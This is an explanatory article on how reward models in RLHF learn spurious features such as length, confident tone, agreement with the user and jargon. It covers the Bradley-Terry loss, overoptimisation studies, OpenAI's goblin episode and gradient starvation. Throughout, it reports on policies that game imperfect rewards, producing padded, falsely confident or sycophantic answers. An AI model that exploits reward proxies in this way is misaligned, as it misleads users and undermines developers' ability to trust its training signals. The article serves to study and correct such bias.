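# Spurious features in reward models, and whether diverse initialisation can prevent them

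## How a reward model is trained and what can go wrong

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number scoring how good the answer is. Developers use reward models to train language models on tasks where nobody can write a rule for quality, such as giving helpful advice. People can usually pick the better of two answers even when they cannot define "better", so developers collect many such choices, fit the reward model to them, and train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

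A reward model learns whatever features predict the choices in its training data. Some of these features, such as correctness, make an answer better, while others, such as length, often only accompany good answers. If the reward model rewards length, the language model trained against it will learn to write longer answers. One proposed remedy is to train one or several reward models from different or richer starting weights.

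### Preference pairs and the scoring layer

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. The reward model's training data consist of preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual set-up, in which the instruction-trained model writes two answers to the same prompt and a human labeller marks the better one. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Labellers sometimes also grade how much better the preferred answer is, but most training recipes discard the grade. Each training example then contains a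 prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, with no record of the reason for the choice.

Developers build a reward model from a language model already trained on a very large body of text. The language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which it normally uses to predict the next token. The developers add a small linear layer that reads the hidden state at the last token of the answer and computes the score as a weighted sum of its entries. Training adjusts the new layer and normally the network beneath it as well. Lambert notes that developers most commonly make only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. Because the new layer reads the pretrained network's hidden state, it can use whatever that network already represents about an answer, including its length, tone and layout, from the first step of training.

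### The Bradley-Terry loss

The training rule comes from a statistical model of contests that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and puts the probability that item i beats item j at p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns this into σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The loss on one preference pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human choice:

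loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. If the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the margin is 0.8, the predicted probability of the human choice is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the margin would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. At a margin of 4, the loss is only 0.018. Gradient descent repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The strength of its push to raise a pair's margin is 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.31 at a margin of 0.8 and only 0.018 at a margin of 4. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little further effect on its weights.

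The loss depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding the same constant to all the scores leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. The loss also doesn't depend on which features of the answers produce a difference.

### Intended features and proxies

An intended feature is a property that makes an answer better and that the reward model is meant to score. A proxy, or spurious feature, is a property that correlates with preference in the training data but does not itself make an answer better. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction, calling intended features "causal", and add the test that changing a spurious feature while holding the causal ones fixed leaves human preferences unchanged. They also acknowledge that annotators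 may prefer longer or more formal answers when the content is equal, which is in slight tension with the test. If annotators do favour length for its own sake, the test fails on their actual choices and holds only for the quality they were supposed to judge. In that sense, calling a feature a proxy is a judgement about what should count.

A proxy can predict the preferred answer throughout the distribution the training pairs come from, not just by chance in a small sample. This is true of the surface cues that the reward model relies on in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which studies how to remove such biases by reweighting the training pairs.

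In a simplified example with arithmetic questions, correctness is the intended feature and length is the proxy. In every training pair, the preferred answer is correct, the rejected one is wrong, and the preferred one is 200 words longer. Real data are never this tidy, but the example isolates the problem. One possible reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and ignores length. Another gives 1 point per hundred words and ignores correctness. A third gives 1 point for correctness and half a point per hundred words. All three score the preferred answer 2 points higher in every training pair, so the training data can't distinguish between them. Their scores diverge when a correct answer has 50 words and a wrong one has 350. The first model scores the correct answer 2 points higher, while the second and third score the wrong answer higher, by 3 points and half a point respectively.

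| Reward model | Margin on each training pair | Loss on each training pair | Score of the short correct answer | Score of the long wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 2 | 0.127 | 2 | 0 |
| Length only | 2 | 0.127 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Mixed | 2 | 0.127 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

All three models rank every training pair correctly and with the same confidence. On the new pair, the length model gives a 95% probability that people prefer the wrong answer, and the mixed model also ranks the wrong answer higher. Testing the models on held-out pairs from the same source would not reveal these errors, because those pairs would have the same 200-word gap.

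The problem could plausibly arise in mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a Bradley-Terry model struggles to learn whether a solution is correct, because that takes symbolic checking, and relies instead on how detailed the solution is. The direction of the error varies in practice. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that an older reward model favours verbose answers, while several newer ones penalise them.

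### Why the error grows in use

Developers use a reward model to steer a policy, the language model that they train or select for high scores. This changes the answers that the reward model scores. A modest error in the reward model would do little harm on answers like those in its training pairs, but it can do more as the answers change.

The simplest method is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. With the length-only model above, best-of-16 returns the longest of sixteen answers, correct or not. As n grows, the selected answer comes from further out in the tail of the length distribution, where answers are longer than nearly all of those the labellers compared.

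Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes the high-scoring ones more probable, over many rounds. To keep the policy from drifting too far, developers usually maximise

average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. For best-of-n the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Rafailov and colleagues explain the penalty as a way to hold the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out its limits. The penalty does not correct any error in the reward model, and the training pairs often come from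 some other model than the one the policy starts from. A policy that never moved would also never improve.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising a policy against an imperfect reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on most of these. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and then fell while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this form from runs with n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results for n up to 60,000.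 In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty acted much like stopping early and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

The fall in the gold score matters more than the gap between it and the learned score. If the learned score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, stronger selection would partly favour noise, but the gold score would keep rising. Because it falls instead, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or another mechanism is involved. A proxy such as length is an obvious candidate, since a score that rewards length keeps rising long after extra words have stopped accompanying correct answers.

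More preference data lets a policy be optimised further before quality declines, but the gains are small. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192. The highest gold score grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only about 40% over that 500-fold range. Their theory implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In both studies the gold standard is itself a reward model, so any spurious feature it rewards counts as quality, and the experiments cannot detect harm from errors that the two models share.

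According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, the reward in ordinary training runs keeps climbing while scores on other evaluations peak and decline, and the policy produces verbose, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. The policy that maximises the penalised objective above has a known form: the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. Rafailov and colleagues solved this for the reward and obtained

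r = β log( policy probability / starting-model probability )

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the margin, so the Bradley-Terry loss applies to the policy directly, and the policy contains the reward implicitly. Proxies enter by the same door. For a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, split the margin into a part from intended features and a part from spurious ones, and the loss depends only on their sum. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods also degrade as the policy moves further from its starting point. Theory worked out for DPO therefore bears on reward models too, so long as both are close to linear in their features.

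### What "initialisation" covers

Initialisation means the weights from which reward-model training starts. Pretraining data has the largest influence on them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a result that Christian and four co-authors published in 2025. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, starting from different language models. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

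Random choices in training also affect what a reward model learns. The pretraining seed sets the language model's initial weights and the sample of text it learns from. The fine-tuning seed typically sets the initial weights of the new scoring layer and the order of the preference pairs. Data order is not strictly part of initialisation, but experiments that change the fine-tuning seed usually vary both. Reward models that differ only in these seeds can agree on held-out pairs and still disagree on a policy's answers, which is known as underspecification.

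### Three separate questions

Whether a different initialisation can keep a reward model away from a proxy depends on which of three things has gone wrong.

One factor is what gradient descent finds first. If both weights in the arithmetic example start at zero, gradient descent changes each in proportion to the average difference in its feature between preferred and rejected answers, as Moya, Semendinger and colleagues derive for DPO. Correctness differs by 1 and length, in hundreds of words, by 2, so the weight on length grows twice as fast. By the time the margin reaches 2, the model gives 0.4 points for correctness and 0.8 per hundred words, and it scores the long wrong answer 2 points above the short correct one. If the network represented length in thousands of words, the difference in length would be 0.2, correctness would get most of the weight, and the short correct answer would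 win. The training pairs are the same in both cases, but the network represents length on a different scale, which its starting weights largely set.

A reward model can also rely on a spurious feature, or proxy, because doing so fits the data best. Real preference pairs conflict with one another, and in a linear model one setting of the weights then normally fits them better than any other. Gradient descent reaches that setting from any starting point if it runs long enough. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues prove, for small margins, that the best fit generally gives the proxy some weight even with unlimited data. Where that holds, changing the initial weights of a linear model changes the path of training but not the result.

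Finally, the three reward models in the table have identical losses on every training pair, so no method that judges them by those pairs can choose between them. Adding a pair in which people prefer the 50-word correct answer to the 350-word wrong one would separate them. The loss on that pair is 0.127 for the correctness model and 3.05 for the length model. Without such pairs, the starting weights and the training procedure determine which model emerges, and the data cannot be used to check whether it is a good one.

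## Which proxies reward models learn, and how they are measured

Training pairs may not separate a proxy from the intended feature, so researchers test finished reward models on new answers that have one without the other. Fein and colleagues tested five models this way. Three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) were at or near the top of a public ranking. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model that uses the DeBERTa network.

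Most of the tests used questions with known answers, which let Fein and colleagues hold correctness fixed while they varied another feature. All five models showed statistically significant biases related to length, expressed uncertainty, the order of answer options, agreement with the user and the style of particular language models.

### Length

For the length test, Fein and colleagues had a Llama model solve school arithmetic problems 100 times each. They kept one correct and one wrong solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model that ignores length should score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often with and without the padding.

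| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct solution | Accuracy, padded correct solution | Correlation of score with length (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.611 (0.597 to 0.624) |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.465 (0.447 to 0.482) |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.296 (0.275 to 0.316) |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.369 (0.350 to 0.389) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.267 (0.247 to 0.289) |

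The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, so its 84% accuracy on padded solutions came from scoring length. The four newer models lost between 7.5 and 25 points on padded solutions. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. That is plausible, but they did not train the same model with and without the curation.

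The correlations in the last column seem to show the opposite, since all five models gave longer answers higher scores. But these correlations pool answers to many different prompts from RewardBench2, a general benchmark. If prompts that invite long answers also tend to get high scores, the correlation will be positive even for a model that penalises padding. Longer answers may also contain more useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that part of the correlation reflects real content, and that an uncorrected reward model's scores level off beyond roughly 100 tokens.

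Comparing answers to the same prompt removes the differences between prompts. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 512 open-ended instructions and found average within-prompt correlations ranging from −0.06 for the AllenAI model to 0.17 for DeBERTa. This measure suits best-of-n sampling, which only compares answers to one prompt, but it cannot separate padding from content. The padded-solution test can, though only on tasks where someone can check that the longer answer is still correct.

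Length was the first of these proxies to be studied closely. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three preference datasets in which the longer answer won 55.7% to 63.1% of the time. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.55 to 0.72. They then balanced the data so that, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. The correlation fell to about −0.1 on two datasets but stayed at 0.62 on the third, so label imbalance could not have been the only cause there.

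### Confidence, answer order, agreement and model style

To test how reward models respond to expressed confidence, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The models generally penalised hedging on wrong answers too, where it is appropriate. On arithmetic questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it in only 0.7% of cases. A policy trained to maximise that score would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

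The test of answer order moved the correct option of a multiple-choice question through positions A to D, which should not change accuracy. On arithmetic questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa and 7.6 for Skywork-Llama-8B. For Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it was only 0.8, so testing on a single benchmark can miss this bias.

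To test whether reward models favour agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues selected questions that the reward model answered correctly on its own, by giving the right option the highest score. They then added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward models switched to the user's answer in between 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. The selection matters because deferring to a user can be reasonable when the model does not know the answer.

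Fein and colleagues tested for model style using ten language models and 4,800 answers. They calculated how probable each answer was under one language model compared with the others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations were weak, with an average size of about 0.1. However, answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored higher with all five reward models, with correlations from 0.18 for DeBERTa to 0.37 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B (each with a 95% interval of about ±0.02). This could reflect a learned preference for familiar phrasing, as Fein and colleagues suggest, but such answers may also have been somewhat better.

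### What a probe can remove

A linear probe looks for a feature as a direction in the reward model's hidden state. Fein and colleagues collected answers with and without a feature, such as hedging, and subtracted one average hidden state from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction p. They then removed that direction from the hidden state h of every new answer:

corrected h = h − (p · h) p

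With scoring weights w, this lowers the score by (p · h)(w · p). If w · p is zero, the score does not change, even if the probe detects the feature perfectly. A successful probe therefore shows that the network represents a feature, but establishing that the reward model uses it requires measuring the change in scores after removal. The method needs no retraining, but someone must first suspect the feature and collect examples of it.

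The correction worked well for length. The AllenAI model's accuracy on padded solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, with little change on short ones. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6% because it had relied almost entirely on length. DeBERTa's pooled correlation with length on RewardBench2 dropped from 0.611 to 0.067 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.087). The AllenAI model's rose from 0.369 to 0.441 (0.423 to 0.460), which is consistent with the correction removing a penalty on long answers. This is another reason not to treat zero correlation as the goal.

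The practical gain was small for strong models. In best-of-64 sampling on arithmetic, mean accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that increase came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, and no other model changed by more than 0.2 points. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell by less than one point.

Removing the hedging direction brought the average penalty to within four points of zero for every model. Results for stated confidence were mixed. Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether the reward model favoured high confidence on questions it got right. Fully removing the confidence direction raised the correlation between this preference and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose preference had carried useful information. The correction for answer order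 helped DeBERTa greatly but did not change Skywork-Llama-8B's results on multiple-choice questions.

Agreement with the user was hard to correct. On MMLU, the correction reduced the AllenAI model's agreement with mistaken users from 50% to 36%. But on questions the model got wrong by itself, it also reduced agreement with users who supplied the right answer, from 83% to 37%. Fein and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell harmful agreement from helpful agreement using the hidden state. These scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while classifiers for length scored between 0.84 and 1.00. The network barely separates the two kinds of agreement along any single direction, so removing one removes much of the other. Model style was also hard to isolate. *Reward Bias Substitution* finds that even successfully correcting one bias can move optimisation pressure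 to another.

### Formatting, jargon and tone

When there is no known correct answer, researchers can edit one feature of an answer and compare which version people prefer with which version reward models score higher. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites avoids mistaking traces of the rewriting for an effect of the feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

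Four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list-formatting pairs, so their preference for lists was close to people's. They disagreed with the majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

Edited pairs can differ in more than the feature being tested. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of padding, the longer answer about exercise also names jogging and cycling and specifies 30 minutes a day, which some readers would count as useful detail. *BiasReducer* (2026) instead collects 1,000 pairs of unedited answers in which people chose the shorter one, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Because the selection includes only cases where people preferred the shorter answer, a reward model that had correctly learned people's average taste could still do badly on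 these pairs.

Regression can examine many features at once without editing anything. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label answers in a dataset of 160,800 human preference pairs for 19 features. Two were intended, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive tone. They then fitted

score = prompt effect + sum of β(feature) × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0) + error

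Each β estimates how many points a feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same. Revel and colleagues compared two OpenAssistant reward models, one trained only on other datasets and one trained on these human preferences as well. The β for harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first model to 2.09 in the second, while the β for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

These coefficients depend on the accuracy of the labels, and Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them. An unlabelled feature can also distort the coefficients. If eloquent answers tend to be longer and length is unlabelled, the coefficient for eloquence will include part of the effect of length. As a partial check, Revel and colleagues reworded 1% of the pairs while trying to preserve their meaning. The later model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74%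 to 71%, and only changes in positive tone had a significant effect.

### Goblins at OpenAI

A regression also can only measure features that someone has thought of in advance. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a proxy that nobody had anticipated. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI traced the increase to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as the others.

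To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. This figure does not measure the size of the preference. The comparison controls for differences between tasks, but outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was supposed to favour.

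OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit also spread to samples without them, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI suggests a feedback loop in which outputs containing the habit entered the data for later supervised training, and it found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit in its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI does not say whether the reward was a model trained on human comparisons, but the case shows that a proxy in one reward can affect behaviour on prompts where developers did not apply that reward.

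One test can detect a proxy without a list of candidates. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the prompt in a training pair with an unrelated one and kept both answers. If the reward model were judging how well each answer fits the prompt, the margin between the two answers' rewards should change a great deal. For the reward model they examined, the margins stayed centred on their original values. The test detects reliance on any feature of the answer alone, including length, layout and favourite words, but it does not identify which feature. It also picks up reliance on legitimate qualities such as clear writing, and it is poorly suited to detecting a preference for answers that agree with the user, because agreement depends on the prompt.

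### Bias in the labels and bias added by training

A reward model that favours long answers may match its labellers' preference, or training may have exaggerated a slight preference in the labels. Fein and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results cannot distinguish these explanations. Distinguishing them requires measuring the same feature in both the labels and the model's scores.

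On one dataset of human choices, Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time, while the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. These numbers are on different scales and cannot be compared directly. A reward model that had learned only that longer answers win 56% of the time could give every longer answer a margin of just 0.24, which matches that rate exactly, and its scores would still follow length almost perfectly. A high correlation may therefore mean that the model failed to learn other features rather than that it gave length too much weight. Best-of-n sampling would exploit the error in either case, because it depends only on which answer scores highest.

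Bharadwaj and colleagues have the most direct evidence, because they compared the training labels, new human judgements and reward-model choices. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs where only one answer used a list, that answer was labelled as better 65.5% of the time. The new judges also liked lists in pairs edited to isolate that feature, so this bias was present in human preferences before training. Answers with jargon were labelled as better slightly more often than not, at 54.4%, but people liked jargon less once the edits had isolated it, while the reward models still scored it highly. Jargon probably accompanied other qualities in the training pairs, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself. Across all five features, the average correlation with preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Since the new judges were not the original labellers, some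 of the gap may reflect a difference between the two groups.

Revel and colleagues can separate the effect of one dataset from the effects of earlier training. The eloquence coefficient fell, which suggests that the human preference pairs did not create the eloquence bias. The bias could have come from the earlier preference datasets or from the pretrained network, and their comparison does not show which. They also did not measure how strongly the human labels favoured eloquence.

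Regression can also be applied to the labels directly. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a reward made of named criteria to the choices of Gemma, a language model given a written constitution to follow. Flattery received a positive weight even though the constitution discourages it, so the regression revealed a bias in Gemma's labels.

Optimising a policy can enlarge a bias again after the reward model is finished. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse agreement with a user's false belief. Let q be the share of the starting model's answers that agree, and let the gap be the average score of agreeing answers minus that of answers that correct the user. With a large KL penalty β, the share of agreeing answers changes by approximately

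q(1 − q) × gap / β

With 30% of answers agreeing, a gap of 0.5 and a β of 1, the share of agreeing answers rises by about 10 percentage points. If the gap is zero or negative, weak optimisation does not increase agreement, but stronger optimisation can if a few agreeing answers have exceptionally high scores. Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to labellers who favour agreement, and conclude that optimisation amplifies this bias but does not create it.

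## Gradient starvation: how an easy feature stops a harder one from being learned

Gradient starvation is one proposed explanation of how training can turn a slight bias in the labels, such as the one towards jargon, into a strong bias in the reward model. Early in training, an easy feature lets the model rank the training pairs correctly. The loss then falls close to zero, which leaves too little gradient to learn a harder feature.

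### A worked example

Suppose that in every training pair the preferred answer is 3 units longer than the rejected one and 1 unit better in quality. A linear reward model scores an answer as a × length + b × quality, so its margin on every pair is 3a + b. Both weights start at zero. Each step of gradient descent adds to each weight

learning rate × (1 − σ(margin)) × difference in that feature

The middle factor is the error signal, which is 0.5 at a margin of zero and shrinks as the margin grows. Both weights receive the same error signal, but length differs by 3 and quality by 1, so a grows three times as fast as b and the weights always have the form (3c, c). The margin is 9c + c = 10c. Length contributes nine tenths of it because its larger difference both makes its weight grow faster and multiplies that weight in the score.

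| Margin on training pairs | Supplied by length | Supplied by quality | Error signal | Margin if length is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.27 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.047 | −2.4 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.0067 | −4 |

At a margin of 5, the model gives the human choice a probability of 99.3% on every training pair. On a new pair in which the better answer is 3 units shorter, length contributes −4.5 to the margin and quality contributes 0.5. The margin is −4, so the model gives the worse answer a probability of 98%.

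If the answers had not differed in length, quality would have had to supply the whole margin of 5, and its weight b would have reached 5 instead of 0.5. That would have taken ten times as much training, so part of the gap is due to slow learning. The rest is starvation, which can be seen by comparing the weights after equal training time. With very small steps, quality alone reaches a weight of 2.6 in the time that the two features together need to reach a margin of 5. The presence of length therefore cuts the weight on quality from 2.6 to 0.5, about a fifth.

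Longer training doesn't fix this. For b to reach 5 with length present, the margin would have to reach 50, where the error signal is about 2 × 10⁻²². Even then, because both weights start at zero, the length weight would be three times b, and the margin on the reversed pair would be −40.

### The general theory

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) gave this mechanism a general form for classifiers trained with logistic loss. In one demonstration, a small network had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When a narrow gap along the horizontal axis was enough to separate them, the network did not use the vertical axis. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser all left this unchanged. Once the points were shifted slightly to close the gap, the network used both axes.

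Their theory covers very wide networks, whose outputs change almost linearly with the weights during training. The outputs on the training examples are then Φθ, where θ is the change in the weights since the start and each row of the matrix Φ holds the derivatives of one example's output. Multiplying each row by the example's label, +1 or −1, turns outputs into margins. The singular value decomposition splits the resulting matrix into separate directions:

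YΦ = U S Vᵀ

Each row of Vᵀ is a feature, a direction in the space of weights. The singular value s(j) is the strength of feature j, and column j of U gives the amount of that feature in each example. The network's response to feature j, z(j), is found by multiplying each example's margin by that example's entry in column j of U, then summing over all examples.

These features don't have to match human concepts. In the worked example, all pairs are identical, so there is only one singular direction, proportional to (3, 1), which combines length and quality into a single feature. They count as two features in the theory only if they vary separately across the pairs.

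Pezeshki and colleagues say that feature i starves feature j if

dz*(j) / d(s(i)²) < 0

where z*(j) is the response at the minimum of the loss, including a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. In words, making one feature stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to the other. The worked example behaves in a similar way. With λ = 0.01, the best weight on quality is 3.36 if the answers have equal length, 1.96 if they differ by 1 unit and 0.52 if they differ by 3.

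To see where the effect comes from, Pezeshki and colleagues replace the weights with one variable α per training example. At the minimum, α equals the example's error signal. The variables follow

dα/dt = η [ log((1 − α)/α) − (1/λ) α U S² Uᵀ ]

where η is the learning rate. The first term is the margin at which an example's error signal would be α. The second is the margin that the example actually receives when the weights are built from the current values of α. Training settles where the two agree. The matrix U S² Uᵀ links examples that share features, so learning from one example changes the error signals of others. At the minimum,

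z*(j) = (s(j)² / λ) × sum over examples of u(i, j) α*(i)

How strongly the model learns to respond to a feature therefore depends on the feature's strength and on the error signals left on the examples that contain it. When another feature raises the margins on those examples, it leaves less signal for learning the first.

Theorem 2 in the paper proves starvation for two features and two blocks of examples. Each feature occurs mainly in one block and overlaps slightly with the other, by an amount δ. If feature 1 is the stronger, strengthening it further reduces the response to feature 2 (dz*(2)/d(s(1)²) < 0). The proof doesn't give the size of this effect, which can be modest. With δ = 0.3, λ = 0.1 and s(2)² = 1, solving numerically for the minimum shows that the response to feature 2 falls from 1.07 to 0.91 when s(1)² rises from 1 to 9. Starvation is much more severe in the worked example,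 where every pair contains both features.

The theorem's assumptions limit what it can establish about real networks. It requires a linearised network, two classes, weak overlap and training that reaches the minimum, whereas developers usually train reward models for a single pass over the data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, call the conditions hard to interpret. The argument about shrinking error signals is more general because it applies at every step of training.

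### From class labels to preference pairs

The Bradley-Terry loss is the logistic loss applied to a difference of scores, so the theory also applies here if each row of the matrix holds the derivatives of the preferred answer's score minus those of the rejected answer's, and every label is +1. *ENCORE* (2025), which combines several safety scores into one reward, derives the gradient of this loss. As in the worked example, the gradient on each score's weight is a sum over pairs of the error signal times the difference in that score.

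A feature that varies between examples can be strong for a classifier, but a reward model learns only from features that differ between two answers to the same prompt. If the two answers were always the same length, length would have zero strength in training, even if the pretrained network represented it clearly.

### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy that they call spectral decoupling. It replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the network's squared outputs:

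loss = sum of log(1 + exp(−margin)) + (λ/2) × sum of output²

The equation for α becomes

dα/dt = η [ log((1 − α)/α) − α/λ ]

U and S cancel, so each example's error signal no longer depends on any other example. At the minimum, every example has the same margin m, which solves 1 − σ(m) = λm. With λ = 0.1, this target margin is 1.63. A strong feature can no longer lower the loss by pushing some examples' margins far above the target while others stay below it. The derivation assumes that the network can reach the target on every example.

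For a reward model, the output to penalise is the margin. Suppose some training pairs have differences (3, 1) and others have (−3, 1). A margin of 1.63 on both requires 3a + b = 1.63 and −3a + b = 1.63, where a and b are the weights on length and quality. This gives a = 0 and b = 1.63, so the model ignores length. If all training pairs have differences (3, 1), the penalty still holds the margin at 1.63, but the weights are 0.49 and 0.16, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 1. The model then gives a (−3, 1) pair a margin of −1.31. It is less confident than it would be without the penalty, but it still ranks the pair wrongly because no training pair separates length from quality.

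Spectral decoupling became known through two early image experiments. In one, Colored MNIST, the network must tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour is a deliberately added proxy that matches the label in 80% of one set of training images, 90% of the other and only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images and spectral decoupling 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned all the methods on the test images, which nobody could do in ordinary use. The experiment shows that a suitable penalty can make the network use shape, but they needed the test labels to find that penalty.

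In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to classify hair as blond or dark. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images, so gender was a proxy for hair colour. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 40.35% with ordinary training to 83.24% with spectral decoupling. Group DRO, a method that needs gender labels, reached 87.78%. The version of spectral decoupling used here penalised distance from a separate target for each class, which added four settings to tune, and it lowered average accuracy from 94.61% to 91.64%.

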